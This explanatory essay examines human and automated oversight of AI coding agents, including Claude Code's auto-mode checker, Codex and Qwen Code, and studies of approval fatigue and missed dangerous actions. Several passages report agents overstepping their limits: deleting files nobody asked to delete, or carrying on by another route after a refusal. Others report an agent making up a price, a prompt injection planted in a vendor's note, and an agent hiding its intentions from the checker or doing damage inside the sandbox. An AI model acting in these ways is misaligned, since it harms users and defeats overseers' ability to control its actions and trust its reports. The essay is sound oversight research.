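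Auto mode also suspends broad permissions that users wrote earlier, and restores them afterwards. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules approving shell commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. For instance, approving every command that starts with "python" lets the agent run any Python program it writes. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among OpenAI's staff, including one person whose settings always allowed a command that starts another agent with no restrictions. Auto mode leaves narrow rules in force, so an approved command with a dangerous option attached can still run unchecked unless the user turns on a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the checker.

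Some limits are firmer than others. If a user says "don't push" (upload code) during a conversation, the checker treats that as a reason to block. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. A developer's personal exception can also override a company's soft denial. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule set by an administrator, which users can't override.

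Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, distinguishes instructions, which are advisory, from permission rules and operating-system barriers, which the software enforces. A checker that interprets prose falls between the two, because the software enforces its verdict but a language model reaches that verdict by judgement.

### How Codex and Qwen Code differ

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a *sandbox*, where the operating system limits which files and networks the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's checker reviews only requests to go outside the sandbox. For Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, *Auto Mode* describes a checker much closer to Claude Code's.

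| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions it reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the working folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the working folder |
| Reads the agent's messages | No | Yes, but not its hidden reasoning | No |
| Reads the results of actions | No | Yes, shortened | No |
| When repeated blocks stop it | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | 3 in a row |

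At that point, Claude Code and Qwen Code return to approval prompts, while Codex interrupts the agent's work on the current request.

Codex's checker can also run commands that only read data, although it rarely does. On the server, it could open "archive" and find the invoices, which the other two checkers can't do. But reading files also exposes it to text planted in them. If "archive" lies inside the sandbox's writable area, the agent can delete it without asking the checker, so the company has to keep the invoices outside that area.

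Qwen Code's checker receives only the first 80 characters of any text the agent writes to a file. If the server agent writes its script at step 5 and runs it at step 7, the checker may not receive enough of the script to determine what it deletes. For tools made by other companies, the checker usually receives only the tool's name, and it blocks most uses that the user hasn't explicitly allowed.

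A good boundary leaves few actions for anyone to review. In an illustrative sample from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions and stayed inside the sandbox for 9,280 of them. The checker reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After the refusals, the agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. At 30 seconds each, a person would have needed six hours to review all 720 requests, but only 90 seconds to answer the agent's three questions.

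### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Later versions extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan, with the health-privacy exception mentioned earlier.

It has since spread beyond coding. By 21 October, Anthropic had it on by default in Claude Science, where the agent runs code and uses outside services. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the following week it would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans.

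The other two companies have been more cautious with their customers. OpenAI still sends Codex's approval prompts to the user by default. Inside the company, though, most Codex desktop use went through the automated checker by April, measured by text processed. Qwen Code added its checker in May as an optional mode.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the change because it sells the agent, and an agent that runs for longer can do more paid work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on business plans submit about 25% more code changes for review, but those users chose the mode and may already have been busier. The company also ran or commissioned most of the safety tests it cites in support of the change.

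### What is left for the person

People still choose the task, set the limits, approve plans and deal with blocked actions, and their ask rules still produce approval prompts.

Anthropic's article *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes customers that limit what agents can do on their own. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers forbid commands that delete a folder and its contents. One engineer there leaves agents running overnight but personally checks any code review an agent writes for another team. Garner Health's platform engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

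An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when working on live production systems and checks each action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. Anthropic, which makes auto mode, recommends the same for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A server with the only copy of a company's invoices surely qualifies, so even Anthropic would want a person to look at step 7.

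### Shared blind spots

The checker may miss the same things as the agent. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested all three products with an agent and a checker from the same company, and for Qwen Code the two were the same model. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another user's files, and the checker allowed it. A second language model has no more information than the first about what is in "archive", which the bookkeeper might know.

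Supporters reply that hiding the agent's explanations from the checker at least stops it from adopting the agent's justifications. When the agent and the checker both lack a fact, the remedy is for people to write it down, as this view already asks them to do. When Yang and colleagues added a rule limiting the task to the user's own files, the checker blocked the same action. But someone has to think of each limit before the agent acts, and auto mode removes one chance to do so by encouraging the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions.

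Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the checker doesn't monitor. They don't regard their checker as protection against such agents and recommend monitoring the agent's reasoning as well.

Critics also object that automated checking takes people out of the loop. Hightower (2026), a commentator on AI engineering, writes that the developer who used to approve every command "leaves the loop". That is correct for most actions. The developer usually isn't on the loop either, since the main appeal of auto mode is not having to watch.

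Anthropic answers that human oversight was often only nominal. In its trial, the checker stopped far more dangerous commands than people did when answering prompts. But Anthropic concedes that for somebody who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". The case for the checker therefore depends on how many people review carefully, and on whether a company can get them to do so for the few actions it can't undo.

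## The case that a person in the loop gives false assurance

Sceptics doubt that many companies will get people to review actions carefully, even the few that are irreversible. They also think a weak overseer can do harm, because having one makes a risky system look acceptable and gives everyone else somebody to blame.

Suppose the company adds an approval prompt before step 7. The administrator has 30 other prompts waiting, sees only the name of a script, and clicks yes. The agent deletes the invoices, just as it would have without the prompt. But the company let the agent onto that server only because a person would have to approve its deletions, and the log now shows that the administrator approved this one.

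### How a weak safeguard can add risk

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and finds two flaws. Evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate without fixing them.

One of his cases is *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. Another shows how blame can shift: after Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work.

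Whether a weak overseer makes things worse overall depends on how much extra risk people accept because of the overseer. Let $n_0$ be the number of harmful actions an agent proposes in a year when it has no overseer and the company restricts it accordingly. Let $n_1$ be the number once an overseer is in place and the company has relaxed, and let $m$ be the overseer's miss rate. The overseer increases the harm if

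$$m\,n_1 > n_0.$$

If a company becomes more confident because a person oversees its AI system, and the number of harmful actions the system proposes rises from 100 to 150 as a result, an overseer who misses 80% of them would let 120 through, 20 more than would have occurred without oversight. If the overseer missed only 10%, the number of harmful proposals would have to grow more than tenfold before oversight increased the total harm. The argument that oversight gives false assurance is therefore much stronger against careless approval than against careful approval. Green's cases show oversight helping to justify a system, but they don't measure how much risk the oversight added.

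### Overseers who could not or would not intervene

The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its 2025 paper, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, lists common mistaken assumptions about oversight and gives a real case for each.

One assumption behind human oversight is that overseers can override the system. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

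Human oversight also assumes that overseers want to prevent harm. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management set targets that rewarded volume. These employees already had the authority to stop a bad notice, so giving them a better way to override the system would not have helped.

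The EDPS also rejects the idea that a decision isn't automated if a person makes the final choice. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to oversee the system as if it were acting alone. That is sensible, though a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are approving without thinking, since most of what an agent proposes may be harmless. The EDPS picked its cases as examples of failure, so they show several ways that oversight can fail, but not how often it does.

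### What a person's answer can change

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify arrangements by how much the person can affect the result. They model each one as an *oracle machine*, a term from the theory of computation for a program $T$ that can pause, send a question to an outside source $f$, and continue with the answer. Here $T$ is the AI system, $f$ is the person, and $T^f$ is the two working together. A question is a *real query* only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. The person can also reply with an emergency stop, but because this ends the run with no result, the option to stop isn't enough to make a question a real query.

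This gives three classes:

- **Trivial monitoring** has no real queries. The person can let the program finish or stop it, but can't change what it produces.
- **Endpoint action** has exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
- **Involved interaction** has more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit. This is a Turing reduction.

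For example, a route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the trip with the driver from the start.

An approval prompt can belong to the weakest class, trivial monitoring, even though the agent has to wait for an answer. This is the case if refusing the deletion at step 7 simply ends the run. If the agent responds to a refusal by looking for another way to free space, as coding agents usually do, the prompt is a real query. Ten such prompts would count as involved interaction even if the administrator approved them all without reading them. The classes therefore describe how much influence a person could have, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that many small exchanges can hide superficial engagement.

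The mathematics also does not account for how hard a question is for a person to answer. In theory, a program could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) options, but nobody can read a list that long.

### Failures outside the person's control

Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five groups: the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands. They drew up the list from consultations with startups and compared it with the literature, so it doesn't measure how often each kind of failure occurs.

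Each kind of arrangement tends to have its own problems. A person who can only stop the system may get tired, trust it too much or lack the courage to halt it. At an endpoint, the outcome depends on one judgement, which the person may have to make with a confusing screen and too little time. Involved interaction gives the person more chances to catch a mistake, but they may tire over a long exchange or lose track of which decisions are theirs.

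The main example critics give is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without needing anything from the employee behind the wheel. She was supposed to hold her hands just off the wheel and her foot just above the brake, because touching either would turn off the self-driving mode.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision. Uber hadn't programmed it to recognise people crossing outside a crosswalk, so it spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The employee had been looking down for almost six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and prosecutors charged her but not Uber.

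The driver may deserve some of the blame, because she might have had time to brake if she had been watching the road. But her job required constant attention to a car that almost never needed it, and US investigators criticised Uber's design as well as her distraction. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the term *moral crumple zone* from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash.

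### Explaining a decision and assigning responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, partly because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. But they say that the more often a person and a machine influence each other, the harder it is to tell who caused the result.

If the server agent asks only for final approval, the record shows that the administrator approved the deletion, but not why the agent chose "archive". If it asks a dozen questions along the way, such as whether old files are disposable and whether folders unopened for a year are leftovers, the record explains the choice much better. But the administrator may have given a dozen reasonable answers that together led to a disaster.

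Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong. If someone could restart the run after each answer, as Shen and colleagues did with the steps of failed coding agents, they could estimate how much that answer raised the risk. This would show who influenced the outcome, although it wouldn't settle who should have known better.

The law doesn't yet reflect these distinctions. The EU's data protection law restricts important decisions that are "solely" automated but, like the AI Act, doesn't specify which arrangement is good enough. Courts haven't always treated the formal arrangement as decisive. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, they treated the score as an automated decision even though a person formally made the final decision.

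### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) presents the broadest recent version of the sceptical case. It argues that current agents are hard to oversee by design, and that using them for a long time weakens the skills people need to oversee them.

The design argument is that the overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task finished. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and repeated requests for approval lead to *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The evidence includes statements by AI companies, complaints from individual developers, and interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which even experienced developers relied too heavily on an agent when they worked in an unfamiliar programming language. This is good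 evidence that some users struggle, but measuring how many dangerous actions they miss requires experiments, which the next section covers.

The evidence on skill loss is more mixed, and the best-known study comes from medicine. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. In the three months afterwards, they found growths in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the tool. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some or all of the drop.

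Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. After they stopped using it, they found polyps of at least 5 mm about as often as before they started. The study was too small to rule out a modest decline.

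Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill in Poland may have been temporary, because the doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance. That would reassure a doctor who stops using AI more than an overseer, who needs those skills while still working with the AI every day.

Coding agents can also leave people with a poor understanding of the code they are supposed to oversee. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. Students with the agent did better on the initial task but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Novices with an agent wrote code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. Students who pasted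 in the instructions or accepted edits automatically also tended to understand less, though they may have been less engaged to begin with. Users still preferred the agent.

That study covered a single session, so it shows that participants failed to gain understanding, not that they lost skill. The same applies to a controlled study described in *Agents That Teach* (2026), in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test.

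Some of the other evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is weaker still. In an essay-writing study summarised in *Brainrot* (2026), people with more outside help had lower brain connectivity, but that could simply mean the tool was doing some of the work. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on "cognitive surrender", which *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes as accepting AI suggestions with little scrutiny and feeling more confident even after the AI has made a mistake. Such surrender is a problem for oversight, but it isn't evidence that anyone has lost a skill.

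None of these studies tested whether people catch fewer mistakes after months of overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues infer from related work that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves confidently worded plans that are easy to skim. If the developer then trains the agent on those approvals, the agent learns to produce more such plans, which makes careful review even less likely. Each step is plausible, and research shows that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. But Mitchell and colleagues present the full loop as a risk and don't claim to have observed it.

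### What might help overseers

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of support: making people think before they approve, choosing carefully which decisions reach them, monitoring the quality of their reviews, training, better scheduling, and better-designed jobs. On the server, some of these might work as follows:

- The administrator lists the folders that are safe to clear *before* seeing the agent's plan. If "archive" isn't on the list, the mismatch is obvious.
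- The company occasionally plants a fake harmful request among the prompts. An administrator who approves it gets a break or more training. Airport security uses a similar method, inserting images of weapons into baggage scans.
- Administrators regularly clear a server without the agent, so they still know what is on it.
- Someone other than the administrator who promised the boss 40 free gigabytes approves the deletions.

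The last of these looks the most useful for the invoices, because it doesn't depend on people noticing their own tiredness. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. The proposals' effect on agent oversight is largely untested, because some of them are new and much of the supporting research comes from other kinds of work.

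### Replies to the sceptics

Supporters of human oversight can answer that bad oversight is a reason to improve it, and the sceptics mostly agree. Mitchell and colleagues propose improvements, as does the EDPS, which asks organisations to give overseers enough time and to protect them from reprisals when they override a system. The supporters' argument rebuts the claim that a person in the loop can never help, but it doesn't justify relying on bad oversight in the meantime.

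Redesign may also have to change much more than the interface. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first.

Green would therefore place the burden of proof on the organisation. A government agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the case before the agency could go ahead. A company could likewise test an approval prompt with planted dangerous actions before giving the agent access to the server. This seems the best answer to false assurance, since the company would know roughly what the overseer catches before relying on their approval.

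Another reply is that a person can be accountable in ways that a permission checker can't. A person can explain a decision, apologise for it, and lose a job over it. But this reply works only if the person had the knowledge and power to decide differently. Otherwise, they are in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something they couldn't control. The people who chose the agent, its access and the administrator's workload are usually better candidates for blame, and a company can be liable whether or not anyone clicked to approve the action.

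If several parties contributed to a harm, courts could divide the liability. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases in which workers developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused.

Someone facing prison or the loss of a benefit may also want to be heard by a person who can respond to their circumstances, even if a program would be just as accurate. This is a strong reason to keep people involved in such decisions, and the evidence about missed errors doesn't refute it. But it applies only when a person actually judges the case, and the staff who processed Robodebt notices didn't review them. It also has little bearing on the file server, where the company just wants to keep its invoices.

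## Do people catch dangerous actions?

People miss many of the dangerous actions that agents ask them to approve. In recent experiments, participants let through from about a quarter to more than four-fifths of these actions, depending on what they could see and how often something was wrong.

### A trial with 1,053 testers

The worst result comes from a trial that Anthropic published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

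The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a permission checker judges each action, blocked 937, or 89.0%. Both blocked 137 of the commands, only auto mode blocked 800, only the tester blocked six, and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
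| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Suppose a company used both, so that a command ran only if the checker and the person each allowed it. Together they would have blocked

$$\frac{137 + 800 + 6}{1{,}053} = \frac{943}{1{,}053} \approx 89.6\%.$$

The person alone blocks 13.6% of dangerous actions and the checker alone blocks 89.0%. Together they block 89.6%, so adding the person to the checker raises the share by 0.6 percentage points.

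The testers also refused only 5.2% of the 116 commands that auto mode's checker missed, compared with 14.6% of the commands it caught. At their overall rate, they would have refused about 16 of those 116 instead of six. The most likely reason is that the danger in those commands was harder for anyone to see, so a person and a checker are not independent safeguards.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even early in a session. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, testers who got through 50 prompts may have differed from the others in other ways, such as working faster.

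### How far the result carries over

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Some may have realized that a destructive command there couldn't hurt anybody. An administrator responsible for a company's only copies of its invoices has more reason to read the prompt.

Other features of the trial probably made the task easier than real work. The testers knew they were under evaluation, and the commands were clearly dangerous. A request to run a script that happens to delete "archive" looks routine, so people would probably miss it more often, and the checker might too.

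Anthropic was also testing its own product. The company hasn't listed the commands, so outsiders can't tell whether they were the kind the checker was built to recognise. It reported only how each judge handled dangerous commands, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

The day after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison said he readily believed the checker was better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He particularly wanted independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection.

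These are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, but the gap is very large. If people caught four times as many dangerous commands when their own files were at stake, they would catch 54%, well short of 89%. The trial is strong evidence against relying on people who answer a stream of prompts while doing something else. It is much weaker evidence against relying on a bookkeeper who gets one question a week about a folder she knows.

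### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

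This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode at the time, and a sensible user would keep manual approval for the riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm across all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse. The comparison does show that people miss some serious, unrequested harm in practice.

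Dangerous actions often get through because nobody is checking them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents destroying or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105 of these. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage could not be fully repaired. People tend to report disasters and not uneventful use, so these numbers can't show how common such damage is.

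However, users often turn off some or all of the approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that skips approval altogether, and 62% of users had used that mode or turned off the prompts for at least one shell command.

### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about handling requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the point of a faster tool.

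These answers are self-reported, and the testers' record suggests that careful reading of requests is either less common or less effective than people think. The survey is more useful for showing what makes people check more closely. About 77% say they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Only 23% would never let an agent delete anything, but 69% are less willing to approve deletions than other requests.

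On the server, a prompt worded "delete the folder archive" would probably get more attention than most prompts. A prompt to run a script might not, and in the altered example, a prompt to mark a folder as scratch space almost certainly wouldn't.

People also ask whether they can undo an action, and Salerno and colleagues suggest including this information in prompts. For example, the warning "this folder has no backup" would give the administrator the most important fact.

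Refusing an action can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. If the administrator refuses to let the agent run the script, the agent may reasonably try deleting the files one by one, unless the refusal covers the whole folder.

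### What the prompt shows

If people miss dangers because the approval prompt doesn't show them, better prompts should help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with harmful requests that often look harmless on their own. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to the auditor. Text planted in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the only problem is the file's contents, which the agent added several steps earlier.

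Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four displays:

| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
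| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last display gives a one- or two-sentence summary that connects the steps in the history, for example that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The person must then decide whether sending it would break the user's limits.

The fullest prompt cut the miss rate by more than half compared with the barest, and doubled the time taken. Most of the gain came from giving people more facts. The benefit of arranging those facts better is uncertain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on several steps in sequence, people with either of the two fullest displays approved 7 of 30 harmful requests. Such a display needs a program that can trace where each file came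 from. Hossain and colleagues' program detected 89.2% of the violations in a separate test, and a person would get no useful warning about the rest.

Even with the most basic prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's trial. The tasks differed in many ways, most notably in how common harmful requests were. They made up half of the volunteers' requests, so the volunteers soon had reason to expect them. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is much closer to real work.

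*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) also used a high share of unwanted actions. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

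Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is understandable, since a real traveller might be glad it did. But 35% also let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do. The prompt described the deletion in plain language, so a clearer description would not have prevented these approvals. These people seem to have accepted the deletion as reasonable.

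### Errors that look reasonable

People make the same judgement about an agent's finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people each, that used a web-browsing agent from Microsoft Research. The agent shows a *trace*, a record of its steps and reasons.

In the first study, people used the agent's ordinary display. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made one up, and only three people noticed.

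The second study compared three summaries of the trace. People caught wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so the ranking is only suggestive. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. The server agent would also have seemed sensible, because it measured the folder, checked the dates and tried its script on an empty directory before deleting the invoices.

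In the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this display with the ordinary one. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to find an error, when people found it | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

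People judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the old display and 37 with the new one. The paper's averages imply that they missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers. The new display therefore helped people find errors faster but didn't help them find more, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. All of these results are uncertain because the study had so few people. The interval for the time saved includes no effect, and the one for confidence only just excludes it.

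A larger study of programming found the same misplaced confidence. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a *silent* error, which the tests didn't catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

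People fixed 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). When they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Laziness doesn't explain it, since people did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases. Dissanayake and colleagues traced where that checking broke down:

1. In 40 cases, people checked something relevant to the task, and did not merely rerun the example or ask the agent to look over its own code.
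2. In 35, the check produced evidence of the error.
3. In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
4. In 26, they fixed the error. (People fixed the other two by less direct routes.)

In one task, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge revealed nothing, but a charge and an equal refund immediately produced the wrong balance. To choose the second test, a person has to think about how this particular code might fail, and the biggest losses came at that step. Similarly, on the server, asking whether another copy of these files exists would expose the mistake, while a generic check that the script runs would not.

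Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent errors, compared with 17% for beginners, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The share of silent errors people fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they saw how their first three solutions had done. Feedback may have helped, although practice could account for some of the increase.

People may stay alert only briefly after seeing the agent fail. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If it holds, people overseeing an agent that is usually right will keep losing their alertness after each failure.

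### How many prompts to send

A company that wants people to look properly has to decide how often to ask them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who catches every danger until they have answered $C$ prompts and then tires. At a load of $\ell$ prompts, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0, \ell - C)\big).$$

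With a capacity of $C = 25$, the reviewer catches all dangers up to the 25th prompt, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A program scores each proposed action for risk and sends the riskier ones to this reviewer. The share of dangerous actions that get through is

$$\frac{\text{dangers it never sends} + \sum_{\text{dangers it sends}} \big(1 - r(\ell)\big)}{\text{all dangers}}.$$

Sending more prompts reduces the first part of the sum and increases the second, because each extra prompt tires the reviewer for the ones that follow. The best policy lies somewhere in between. Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions:

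| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangers let through at that share | Dangers let through if it sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 prompts | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 prompts | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A prompt about a harmless action therefore takes time and uses up attention that the reviewer may need for a later prompt. If the server agent asks about ten deletions, this reviewer is fresh for all of them. If it asks about all 1,000 of its steps and the fatal deletion comes 700th, the reviewer has a 20% chance of stopping it.

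This result comes from a simulation and follows from its assumption about how people tire. The 64% to 72% range also shouldn't be used as a target. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, so it made sense to send most of them for review. When 20 actions in 1,000 are dangerous and a program can rank actions by risk even moderately well, the best share to send is surely far smaller.

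The model also overestimates rested reviewers, as Turan acknowledges. It assumes they catch every dangerous action, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in their sessions. If that figure is roughly right for ordinary users, cutting the number of prompts can't help much by itself.

In Yan's study, people who saw fewer prompts were no more careful. The group that had to review every action saw 18 prompts and approved 40% of the unrequested actions. A second group set standing rules before the simulated day began, and mostly chose "ask" (114 of 140 rules). They saw about 11 prompts, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them. A third group saw only ten prompts, because a model had handled the rest, and approved 46%. People in these two groups may have assumed that the rules or the model had already dealt with the danger. However, the rules affected which actions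 people saw, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

### Where to put the person

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of approval prompts, a hint that a person's attention is more useful on a few larger decisions than on many small ones. Reviewing fewer decisions also leaves more time for each. An administrator with ten minutes to review a run of 1,000 steps has 0.6 seconds per step, but would have two minutes for each of five larger decisions.

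People can review a plan before any damage is done, but they can catch the mistake only if the plan mentions "archive". If the plan is just "find old files and delete them", the agent hasn't made the mistake yet. The plan would also look reasonable, and that is what misled people in the Microsoft studies. Approving the plan therefore doesn't replace a later check, once the agent has chosen the folder.

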